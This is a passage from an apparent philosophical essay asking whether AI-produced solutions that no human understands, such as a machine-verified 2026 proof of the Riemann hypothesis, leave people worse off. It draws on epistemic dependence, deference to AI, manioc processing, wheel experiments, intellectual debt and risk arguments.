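Other attempts followed quickly. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists a 45-page outline of the shorter proof, also by Rubinstein, and a 73-page account, produced by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University with Claude, that specifies which steps it takes on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

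Within ten days of the release, the company Axiom had also extended the method to a more general version of the hypothesis that covers families of number systems, though the result still depends on three published theorems. Applying an explanation to a similar case is one of the abilities on Hills's list, but Axiom builds AI systems for mathematics, so its success doesn't show that any human can do this yet.

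AI systems drafted much of this explanatory writing, so it calls for some caution. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof did not match the written proof OpenAI announced with it. A readable account of the Riemann proof could likewise explain a different argument from the one the kernels checked. Naskręcki reduces this danger by linking each step in his atlas to the Lean source.

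Tao also worries that AI-written mathematics can be too smooth. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he annotated in frustration as a young man. He says he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

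Length is clearly one of the causes here, and so is breadth. Secrecy isn't, at least for the proof itself, since anyone can download it. As for breadth, Zador sorted the Lean files by topic in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and found that the steps were spread over about 12 fields of mathematics, more than in any of the four other proofs he examined, and that 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. He warns that he isn't a mathematician and that software generated the map, so the exact figures don't mean much. But few people know a dozen fields well enough to follow an argument that keeps moving between them, even if a group of specialists could manage it together.

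It is less clear whether an idea is missing. Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. But Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment" (quoted by McBurnett). Both could be right, since a proof may be long because it uses only old concepts. Four days after the release, Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought it impossible to say whether the proof contained ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere. Nothing so far suggests that the proof is beyond human understanding. In two weeks people have mapped it, shortened it and explained some of it, as one would expect if it were long but comprehensible.

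### Whether a certificate is enough

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof only a computer can follow is not enough. They point out that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could understand a proof and share it, and since each reader could in principle check it alone, readers didn't have to take anyone's word for it. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof should still be intelligible and shareable in this way.

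They admit that mathematicians' proofs are full of gaps and tacit assumptions, and often contain small mistakes. They describe the standard account, on which such proofs can still establish their conclusions because someone could in principle turn them into formal ones. If so, it seems strange to deny that a complete formal proof establishes its conclusion. Anyone can also rerun the checks on Alpöge's code, though a person who does so has to trust the checker and learns nothing about primes.

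A proof that mathematicians can read and share may still fail to prove its theorem, as one rival proof did. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then formalised the draft, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

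Others accept the certificate and leave explanation for later. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, congratulated Alpöge, and said they looked forward to work that would help explain its ideas. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought distilling its ideas would take years. The certificate is already useful, because mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*) and can now drop that condition without understanding Alpöge's proof.

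Mathematicians had a smaller version of this argument fifty years ago, over the proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by showing that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours confirming that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample, which was more than any human could check by hand.

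In a 1979 paper, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can look it over and verify it. No one could survey the new proof, so he thought anyone who accepted it had changed what "proof" means and let something like an experiment into mathematics. He imagined Martians who admire a brilliant mathematician named Simon so much that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought we trust computers in the same way, except that we have good evidence that they are reliable. Tymoczko was prepared to accept the theorem and the new meaning of "proof", whereas De Toffoli and Duede would rather keep proofs intelligible.

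Appel and Haken understood their own strategy and left only the cases to the machine, whereas in the Riemann proof the machine also supplied many of the ideas. By 1997 another team had cut the cases for the four-colour theorem to 633, but they still needed a computer. There may be no deeper reason why four colours are enough than that every one of those cases happens to work out. If so, even a better mind, such as an AI system, would have no further explanation to find.

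Whether Alpöge's release counts as a proof depends partly on what the word means. Tao's essay offers a way to avoid that question. He published it three months before the release and based it on a lecture he gave that July. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, repeatedly finds it inadequate, and ends up with five stages of work. Someone has to generate a proof, verify it, and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept it. Finally, they have to work the result into the definitive theory of its field, which he calls canonicalization. By that point the result has "its right proof rather than its first proof", and students learn it from textbooks.

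Tao argues that these goals tended to advance together in the past, so mathematicians could reward the first and expect the rest to follow. He warned that AI might advance some of them without the others, and that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. The Riemann proof fits this description closely. It passed the first two stages within about a day of its release, the third is under way, and the last two have barely begun. Sernau's shorter version is a step towards the right proof, but Tao thinks canonicalization also requires broad agreement among mathematicians.

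Tao considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even when a computer has verified it. "Incomplete" seems a better description than "empty triumph". The theorem is true and people can build on it, but the proof doesn't yet give mathematicians much of what they wanted from it.

### A detector nobody would have drawn

There is a similar case in physics, though with weaker verification. Gravitational waves stretch and squeeze space by minute amounts, and detectors such as LIGO pick them up by sending laser light down two long arms and comparing the beams that come back. "Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors", published in 2025 by Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, describes a program that designs such detectors. The program starts with a large, flexible arrangement of lasers, mirrors and other parts, simulates its sensitivity, and repeatedly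 adjusts the parts to improve it. In simulation, dozens of its designs beat the best human plans for the next generation of detectors. The team put fifty of them in a public collection for other physicists to study.

Adhikari told the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy, for a 2025 article in *Quanta Magazine*, that the program's early designs looked alien, with no sense of symmetry or beauty: "It was just a mess." One design included an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before it reached the sensor. The physicists could see every mirror in it and knew the laws that governed the light. They could also have removed the ring in the simulation and watched the sensitivity drop, but none of this would have explained why the ring helped.

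Eventually they realised that the program was probably using a way to reduce quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out on paper decades earlier, but that no one had tried in an experiment. Until they connected that idea with the design, someone looking at the drawings could easily have concluded that the program had found something beyond human comprehension.

### "Not yet" and "never"

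A solution that no one understands yet is therefore different from one that no human could understand, even if people are equally baffled by both. In the first case, the woman's doctor might find out next year why the delay matters, or a student might devote her career to the question. In the second, every attempt to understand the solution will fail, though the people trying may never learn that understanding it was impossible.

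The comparison between the two imagined futures works much better with "not yet" solutions, which people could understand but don't, because the solutions have to be the same in both futures. If no human could understand the third drug, then the patient in the comprehensible future must be taking a different drug, or her doctor must have a different kind of mind. Understanding is then no longer the only difference between the two futures.

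Such a future might also last. Tao expects AI systems to produce verified proofs faster than people can write readable accounts of them, and readable accounts faster than people can absorb them. If the same happened with drugs and power grids, each solution might take a team of specialists a few years to understand, and a thousand new ones might arrive before the team finished. Nobody would understand most of these solutions, even though people could understand any one of them given enough time.

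## Depending on experts, and what changes when no human is the expert

A sceptic could say that a future of solutions nobody understands would be much like the present. The argument has three premises. First, almost everyone already relies on things they don't understand. Most people who take a drug don't know how it acts, and most people who send a text message couldn't explain how it arrives. Second, people lose nothing by this, or nothing they can't bear to lose. Third, relying on an AI system is the same kind of dependence as relying on a doctor or an engineer. If all three are true, such a future would take away nothing that people haven't already learned to do without.

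The hedge about what people can bear matters because anyone who says that people can bear a loss has admitted that there is one. People today put up with not understanding their phones partly because they get something in return, such as time to become good at something else. But the two futures are equal in everything except understanding, so nothing would make up for a loss of understanding. To defeat the claim that understanding is good in itself, the sceptic has to argue more boldly that people lose nothing at all.

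### Why it can be rational not to think for oneself

Almost everyone lives by things they don't understand. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He doubts he could do it at all for relativity, given his long, unsuccessful struggle with freshman calculus.

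Hardwig thinks such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim, and a layman has good reasons to think that she does. The layman then has good reasons to believe the claim, but they are odd because they concern the expert and not the claim. He knows that she is trained and has done the necessary research. If he passes the claim on to a friend, the friend relies on him and he relies on the expert. Hardwig insists that such a chain must end with someone who has the evidence.

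Hardwig calls it a romantic ideal to expect a responsible layman to learn enough to check what the expert tells him. Someone who tried to live by this ideal would end up with crude, untested beliefs about most things, and a patient who wants to check up on his doctor generally has to ask other doctors. Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself." The layman may raise objections, but he has to let the expert decide whether they are any good. He can refuse to defer if he has reason to think the expert is lying, biased or covering for colleagues, and when the best experts disagree he may have to suspend judgment.

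Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors about very short-lived particles. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 on collecting data, then split into five groups to search more than two million photographs, from which they isolated 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the results had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machines.

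Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows a team's result, and leaves the choice to the reader. A person may be able to know something without having the evidence for it, or even understanding it. For example, Hardwig might know that a quark is a fundamental particle because an eminent physicist told him so, even though he has no idea what either term means. Alternatively, perhaps only the team knows the result, and each member is entitled to say "we know" but not "I know".

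Hardwig's case for deferring to experts is persuasive, but it is about what people should believe and doesn't show that they lose nothing by deferring. Someone who can't read Russian is rational to trust a translator about what a Russian poem means, but she may still wish she could read the original.

### What an expert can't simply tell you

If a colleague tells you that the last train leaves at 23:40, you know as much about it as she does. Understanding is harder to pass on, because the listener himself has to connect the fact with the reason for it, which the man with the burned house couldn't do.

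How much work this takes depends on what the listener already knows. An electrician who hears only that a connection had come loose understands at once why the house burned. Most people need examples, questions and some practice, which is why schools have teachers. Heidari and Mohseni follow Pritchard in holding that people can acquire knowledge from testimony, but must grasp something for themselves to understand it.

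People who depend on human experts usually get facts from someone who understands the explanation behind them, or who could ask someone who does. A patient, for example, gets the facts from a doctor, who can call a colleague if necessary. If the facts come from an AI system instead, the patient may get exactly what she got before, but if no human has grasped the explanation, neither her doctor nor anyone the doctor could call can give it to her.

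### From "I understand" to "no one could"

In his 1917 Munich lecture "Science as a Vocation", the German sociologist Max Weber said that a streetcar passenger who isn't a physicist has no idea how the car gets moving, and doesn't need to know, since he can count on it to run. Weber denied that modern people know more than others about the conditions they live under, and he thought people in tribal societies knew far more about their own tools. He said modern people instead have the knowledge, or at least the belief, that they could find out about these conditions at any time if they wanted to, and that no mysterious forces are at work.

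The woman who was cured of kidney disease also went home by tram. She is in the position of Weber's passenger in the comprehensible future, but in the incomprehensible one no engineer could explain the power station to her.

People can stand in four different relations to a solution:

- *I understand it*, as the engineer who designed Weber's streetcar did.
- *Someone understands it*, though I don't. This is the passenger's position, and nearly everyone's with respect to nearly everything.
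- *Someone could understand it*, but nobody does yet. The extra ring in the gravitational-wave detector was like this until physicists worked out what it was probably for.
- *No one could understand it*, because it is beyond any human mind.

The philosophers Boge and Paul Grünke extend Humphreys's definitions to cover something close to the last of these. They call a process fundamentally opaque if no one can know everything about it that matters.

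Someone understands the drug and the text message, the sceptic's everyday examples, whereas the incomprehensible future consists mostly of things that someone could understand but nobody does. This difference undermines the claim that the dependence is of the same kind. But Weber's passenger doesn't always lose the option of finding out how things work. Suppose no human understands the power station, but an AI tutor could explain it to anyone willing to study for a year. The passenger would still have that option, even if nobody had ever taken it up. (Whether the tutor's own grasp might count as the understanding we care about is a separate question.) He loses the option only if the tutor has no explanation, or has one that would take several lifetimes to follow. Even then he might not notice, because without a living expert he lacks the best evidence of whether humans can understand the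 thing at all.

The assumption that someone understands can overstate what experts know. Weber went on to bet that if there were economists in the hall, almost every one would explain differently how money can buy things.

More often, a group understands something although no member grasps the whole. The 99 physicists are an example of this collective understanding. The philosopher Kenneth Boyd warned that if no member has to grasp anything, the group's understanding is empty, and Heidari and Mohseni take up his concern. A thousand people could each check a share of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and together confirm every line, without anyone learning why the hypothesis is true. Heidari and Mohseni therefore require that the human members each grasp some part, and that the group as a whole be able to check and contest the result.

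It also seems that somebody has to understand how the parts fit together. A physicist who counts particle tracks doesn't need to know how to build the detector, but she should have some idea of how a faulty one would affect her counts. Without overlaps like that, the team would understand 99 separate pieces of the experiment but not the experiment as a whole.

### Whether reliability is enough

In reply to the sceptic, Heidari and Mohseni argue that depending on a human expert is acceptable because a member of the community still has the understanding, and others can question, challenge and hold that person to account. If no human understands what an AI system has produced, the community's understanding has a gap.

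They also consider the objection that science loses understanding all the time. Few physicists can derive the results that their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. They reply that when people gave up a task in the past, the understanding it required usually moved to specialists, toolmakers or teachers, whereas AI can take over a task and leave no human with that understanding. Earlier tools also left people to judge the results, but AI can check and criticize them too.

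Some of this belongs to the case from risk, because we question experts and hold them to account largely to catch mistakes and fraud, and the two futures have equally few of either. The contrast between human and machine is also less sharp than it first looks. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same way as AI systems. A radiologist may spot a tumour without being able to say what gave it away. People also question AI systems all the time. But Heidari and Mohseni argue that these systems aren't accountable for what they say, since no profession can sanction them and they have no reputation to lose, though their developers can be held to account. They allow that this could change.

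Even if AI systems were proven safe, the gap in human understanding would remain, and Heidari and Mohseni say such proof would not weaken their claim that understanding is valuable in itself. They may be correct, but this is the claim the sceptic denies. Their reply shows that dependence on AI can be of a new kind, but not that this kind is worse when nothing goes wrong, unless we already assume that understanding matters for its own sake.

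Other philosophers have debated whether people should rely on such systems at all. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from a widely held view that scientists who can't check each other's work need to trust one another, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. If an AI system is opaque by its nature, there is nobody scientists could trust to understand what it has learned.

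Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, thinks this asks for too much. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists can't trace how it reaches its predictions, but they can compare them with shapes measured in laboratories. A blind test in 2020 used proteins whose measured shapes were not yet public. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system if there is strong empirical evidence that it is reliable in a given context, and if trustworthy researchers did the testing properly.

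So Ortmann keeps human experts, but they understand the test and need not understand the system. Hardwig's chain of authority still ends with a person who has evidence, but it is evidence that AlphaFold2 is usually right. For a protein that no laboratory has measured, nobody may have more direct evidence of the shape. Duede, who criticised the Riemann proof with De Toffoli, accepts that scientists can have good grounds for relying on systems of this kind, but argues that the grounds are philosophically new. He calls relying on a track record alone "brute inductivism". *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (2025) uses the phrase too, and warns that past success does not guarantee success in unfamiliar settings.

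That warning is serious for anyone using these systems now. In the two futures, however, the systems are reliable and will stay so, so Ortmann seems right that people may rely on them. People can still wish they understood a system they are entitled to rely on.

### How far to defer

Even a reliable system is sometimes wrong, and the people who use it sometimes have information that it lacks. Zagzebski has argued that when someone recognises an authority as more reliable than herself, she should let the authority's judgment replace her own reasons instead of weighing the two together. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the corresponding view about machines "AI preemptionism" and explains that it appeals because people lose accuracy when they only partly defer to a more reliable system.

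Suppose a diagnostic system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor working alone answers 75% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 400 cases they will disagree in about 110, and the system will be right in 95 of those and the doctor in 15. The doctor will get 380 cases right if she always follows the system, but 300 if she trusts herself whenever they disagree.

She could do better still if she could tell which cases were the 15. Lange therefore thinks people should count a system's answer as a weighty reason alongside their own reasons, and should usually defer to it, but should hold back in four situations:

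- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

A doctor who knows that the patient moved during the scan would have a reason of the last kind.

Lange gives several reasons for this caution. When a system has a good track record, people are tempted to assume it has already accounted for whatever they know. Human experts can reveal trouble by hesitating, contradicting themselves or visibly breaking the rules of their field, but a machine's output often lacks such signs. A doctor who gives up her own reasons in favor of an unexplained verdict is also left without any. Lange adds that people who keep weighing their own evidence are less likely to lose their skills.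 He wrote in 2025 that few systems then in use met his conditions, though some narrow tools for reading medical images came close.

Most of his conditions call for knowledge more than understanding. A doctor in the incomprehensible future can find out what a system's testers covered, look up its record of errors and ask a second system. She is less able to notice a relevant fact that the system missed, because knowing how a treatment works helps a doctor tell which facts about a patient are relevant. But noticing such facts is a practical benefit of understanding, and the two futures should be assumed to share those benefits. If the systems miss nothing important, then on Lange's account she should defer to them.

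### Techniques that nobody understood

A better-prepared sceptic would deny the earlier concession that somebody usually understood how things like the drug and the text message worked. People relied on techniques that nobody fully understood long before there were doctors, and general anaesthesia is a fairly recent example.

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root containing compounds that release cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape it, grate it, and wash it to separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid. They boil the liquid for a drink, but leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the immediate sickness, so the rest of the procedure looks like wasted effort. But people who only boil the root can slowly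 poison themselves, and the damage may take years to appear.

Henrich asks the reader to imagine a mother who thinks for herself and drops the steps in preparing manioc that seem to do nothing. Her family would eat well and save hours of work. They would fall ill much later, with nothing to connect the illness to the missing steps. He notes that the Portuguese took manioc to West Africa without the Amazonian way of preparing it, and that centuries later chronic cyanide poisoning was still a health problem in parts of Africa.

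Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, use a simpler set of steps to show why judging each step separately can mislead. From published measurements, they estimate that peeling removes about half of the cyanide, a day of soaking removes 31% of what is left, and 25 minutes of boiling removes 45% of what is left after that. They count grating on its own as removing nothing. But grating breaks open the plant's cells and lets an enzyme reach the toxic compounds, so they assume, for illustration, that it raises the effect of soaking to 41%. Boiling alone then leaves 55% of the cyanide. Peeling, soaking and boiling together leave about 19%, and adding grating lowers that to 16%.

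The mother in Henrich's example is imaginary, and the chemistry doesn't show what the women who prepare manioc think. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues ran an experiment with French students to test whether a technique can improve without people understanding it better.

The experiment used a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each, which rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel goes faster when the weights are close to the hub, which makes it easier to spin up, and when its balance is off-centre in the right direction, which gives it a better start. Students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the next in the chain saw the last two settings and their speeds before starting. Afterwards, every student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster.

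The wheel's average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to about 146 for the fifth and last, close to the maximum possible of about 154. But the last students understood the wheel no better than the first, with average test scores of 4.5 and 4.6 out of ten respectively.

Another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at much the same rate. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and only six of the 56 people who inherited one got a theory that covered both factors. People who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, probably because they had tried only the settings their theory recommended.

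François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their own account of the dispute, explains that the students could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", and that "no difference" was always wrong. A student who assumed that the three answers were about equally common would have lost a third of the marks, which might have hidden any improvement. The Lyon team built their own wheel, wrote longer tests without the "no difference" option and added a control group who never used the wheel. In their chains, understanding improved as the wheel got faster.

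Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran the experiment a third time for *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), in Gothenburg, with 90 people and without the "no difference" option. The wheels got faster again. In all three experiments, people tended to do slightly worse on their first attempt than the person before them, as if they had set aside what they inherited to try something for themselves. Högberg and colleagues doubt that the experiment can settle the matter, because it records what people do with the wheel and not how they think. They also argue that people reason about causes while learning from each other, and that it is a mistake to treat social learning and causal reasoning as alternatives.

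The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. According to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Derex's team accepts that intelligence plays some part. The students had useful hunches about where to put the weights and didn't try settings at random. Osiurak's finding that understanding grew doesn't mean that it became complete. The sceptic needs to claim only that people can perfect a technique while understanding it poorly, and the later experiments don't refute that. If that claim is right, Weber was too confident that people in tribal societies understood their tools.

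### What the long history proves

This history does help the sceptic. Part of the unease about a future that nobody understands comes from the thought that nobody has ever lived that way, but people have long relied on particular techniques that nobody understood. The Tukanoans married, told stories and buried their dead on a diet that nobody could have explained. Anyone who thinks that a life loses its point when nobody understands what it depends on would have to say that the Tukanoans' lives had lost theirs, which is hard to believe.

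The Tukanoans lacked an explanation for only some of their techniques. A Tukanoan woman may not have known why the starch had to stand for two days, but she understood how to weave a basket and why her neighbours were quarrelling. In a future run on solutions no human understands, people would lack that understanding of medicine, the power supply and the economy all at once. A lack of understanding that hardly matters in one part of life could matter a good deal when it affects nearly every part.

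The larger problem is with the inference, because a lack can be so old and widespread that no one remarks on it and still be a lack. For most of history, a large share of children died before they grew up, and surgeons operated without anaesthetic. People bore these things because they had to, and nobody concludes that they lost nothing. The sceptic may answer that dead children and painful operations are obviously bad, whereas not understanding manioc is bad only when it leads to poisoning. That could well be true, but the argument then rests on a view about what is good for people rather than on history.

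A chemist might visit a village that has always prepared its manioc perfectly and show the people how grating releases the cyanide. They would go on cooking as before and be no healthier. If they still gained something worth having, beyond the enjoyment of the visit, then they lacked it before the chemist came.

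## The case for understanding that rests on risk

The villagers who prepare their manioc perfectly still have a practical reason to listen to the chemist. A trader might bring them a new variety with twice as much cyanide, and the old procedure might not remove enough of it. People who knew only the steps would learn about the problem when someone fell ill, but a person who knew what grating and soaking do could work out what to change.

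The risk-based case for understanding doesn't depend on understanding being good in itself. It consists of several arguments that rest on different facts, so an assumption that removes one danger may leave another in place.

### What understanding protects against

A solution can pass its tests and still contain an unnoticed error. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records it had learned from, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Anyone who knows what asthma does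 to the lungs can see that something is wrong with the ranking, but the network's overall accuracy did not reveal the error.

A solution that works today may also stop working when conditions change. A physicist who uses the ideal gas law knows that it ignores the forces between molecules, so she distrusts it when a gas is so compressed that the molecules crowd together. Someone who had only a long record of the law's correct predictions would have no reason to distrust it then. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt* (2019), compares such a person to a chicken that expects the farmer to keep bringing feed because he always has. He also describes how MIT students altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that no human could see the change, and Google's image recogniser then classified it as guacamole with complete confidence.

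People might have to manage without the AI, for example after a war or because its owner withdraws it. They would then have to repair or replace what it had built without being able to ask it for an explanation. *The Industrialization of Research* describes how the necessary skills could disappear. If an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities have a reason to train fewer students, and eventually too few people are left who can correct the AI. Good written instructions would help for a while, but the people in Forster's story had full instructions for the Machine, and these were no use once the Mending Apparatus itself broke down.

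Finally, a system may work perfectly but serve the wrong ends, and the results would often, but not always, reveal this. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) separates outputs that people can check independently from those they can't. A biopsy can check a program's classification of a mole as cancerous, but no later event can confirm that the program chose the best candidate for a job, because a rejected candidate may have been better and the hiring committee may disagree about what "best" means. An economic plan is more like the hiring decision. Economists who can't see the plan's trade-offs can only compare its results on the measures they thought to collect.

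Heidari and Mohseni argue that people can't rely on an AI system alone to confirm that it will stay accurate in new areas or that it pursues human ends. Until people have another way to check, they need humans who understand.

A software-generated explanation may not provide such a check. Robbins compares it to a translation from a language that nobody else can read, because people who can't follow the original system can't tell whether the explanation is faithful to it. The villagers' chemist, however, can test her explanation by grating some manioc and measuring the cyanide.

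### Intellectual debt

Zittrain says that people take on intellectual debt when they use an answer before anyone can explain it. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and an explanation of how it works followed in 1995. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, still says that its mechanism is unknown. As with a loan, people get the benefit first. The explanation may come soon afterward, a century later, or never.

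Zittrain takes the idea of intellectual debt from technical debt, which programmers build up when they patch a system in a hurry and leave it more tangled than before. In 2012 a routine patch at the Royal Bank of Scotland went wrong. Millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments, and one man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't post bail.

Intellectual debt can build up within one organization, such as a bank, and also between systems that belong to different people. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary used book about fly genetics on sale at Amazon for just over $1.7 million. The next cheapest copy cost $2.1 million, and both prices went up every day. Eisen worked out that one seller always charged 99.83% of the other's price, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller always charged 127.059% of the first one's price, probably because it didn't have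 the book and would need to buy the first seller's copy if anyone ordered it.

Each round of price changes multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At one round a day, a $100 book would pass $1.7 million in six weeks.

Either seller could have explained its own rule in a sentence, so the trouble came from how the two rules combined. Eisen could work out the rules with a little arithmetic because they were simple. If both sellers had used systems nobody could explain, he would have had much less chance of finding out why the prices were absurd. Stock markets can go wrong in a similar way, as in 2010, when automated trading wiped more than $1 trillion off the main US share indices for 36 minutes.

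Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impossible. A thousand solutions make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. A pharmacologist who knows how drugs work can skip most combinations and concentrate on likely problems, such as drugs broken down by the same enzyme. Without that knowledge, people tend to discover interactions when a new drug reaches the market and patients are harmed, which Zittrain says is often how it happens now.

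Zittrain accepts that people will keep using answers nobody can explain. He thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, and that people can enjoy a machine's pizza recipe without knowing why peanut butter goes with banana. He wants society to keep a balance sheet of where it relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can start with the ones where failure would matter most. He also suggests that companies deposit the hidden data and algorithms behind widely used systems where academics could study them.

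### A worked example

How much reliability or output is it worth giving up for understanding? Suppose a system that people understand yields 100 units of benefit a year, and an opaque one yields 104. Each has the same probability p of a fault in any year, and a fault costs 300 units. People who understand their system can prevent 80% of that loss, so a fault costs them only 60. The expected yearly results are:

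- comprehensible system: 100 − 60p
- opaque system: 104 − 300p

The two are equal when 240p = 4, which makes p one in sixty, or about 1.7%.

| Yearly chance of a fault | Comprehensible system | Opaque system | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 104 | Opaque, by 4 |
| 1% | 99.4 | 101 | Opaque, by 1.6 |
| 1.7% | 99 | 99 | Neither |
| 5% | 97 | 89 | Comprehensible, by 8 |

The numbers are invented, and changing them can move the break-even point a long way. If understanding prevented only 20% of the loss, the chance of a fault would have to exceed 6.7% before the comprehensible system was the better choice. If a fault caused a loss of 3,000 units instead of 300, a chance of 0.17% would be enough. For the worst faults, even the expected result overstates the value of the opaque system, because a society that doesn't survive a fault won't have the later good years that were supposed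 to offset the loss.

A critic would probably question the assumption that both systems fail equally often. The opaque system may yield more because it is better designed, and it may fail less often for the same reason. If the comprehensible system had a fault in 4% of years and the opaque one in 2%, their expected results would be 97.6 and 98. The opaque system would then do slightly better, even though each of its faults did five times the damage.

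When p is zero, risk gives no reason to favor understanding, and the opaque system, which yields 4 units more, is better unless understanding is worth more than 4 units in itself. In the two imagined futures, the systems also yield the same amount, so the comprehensible future is better if understanding has any positive value of its own.

### The objection from medicine

Medicine has long taken on intellectual debt by using treatments that no one could fully explain, and patients have mostly been glad not to wait for an explanation. William Morton demonstrated ether anaesthesia in 1846. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, a review of research on these drugs, reports that it is still unclear which of their molecular targets matter most for anaesthesia. The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS, 2024) says that scientists don't know exactly how some anaesthetics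 work. Yet more than 300 million people a year have a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, which cites *The Lancet*.

Early chloroform patients took a real risk. *Death from Chloroform* (1869) reports the physician Henry Gibbons's count of 188 recorded deaths, 24 of them in 1868. The count doesn't show how many of those patients an explanation of chloroform's effects would have saved. Without an anaesthetic, many people would have faced surgery awake or refused it.

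Lithium is an even better example for the objector, because bad explanations led to its use as a treatment. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania. He had tried it because of ideas about uric acid that Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls completely false. Lithium also seemed to calm Cade's laboratory animals, but Belmaker points out that injecting it into the abdomen causes painful ulcers, which would make any rodent move less.

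Cardiologists recommended lithium chloride to heart patients as a substitute for table salt, and many of them died of lithium poisoning. Doctors learned to use lithium safely once a new instrument, the flame spectrometer, let them measure its level in the blood. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou found by experiment that he could give it safely if he kept that level within a certain range. He didn't need to know what it did to the brain, and nobody fully knows even now. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reviews many possible explanations. One of the most promising is that lithium inhibits a particular enzyme, but that enzyme acts on more than a hundred other molecules, and it is hard to say which of them matter to patients.

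Schou did understand that the danger depended on the drug's concentration in the blood. But careful measurement protected his patients without an explanation of how the drug worked.

The philosopher Alex London generalised from such cases in 2019, arguing that in medicine a tested result often deserves more trust than the theory meant to explain it. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as they could from women with cancer because they believed this would keep the disease from returning, and they stopped only after trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They had to stop early because cancer and death were both more common among those taking the supplements. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

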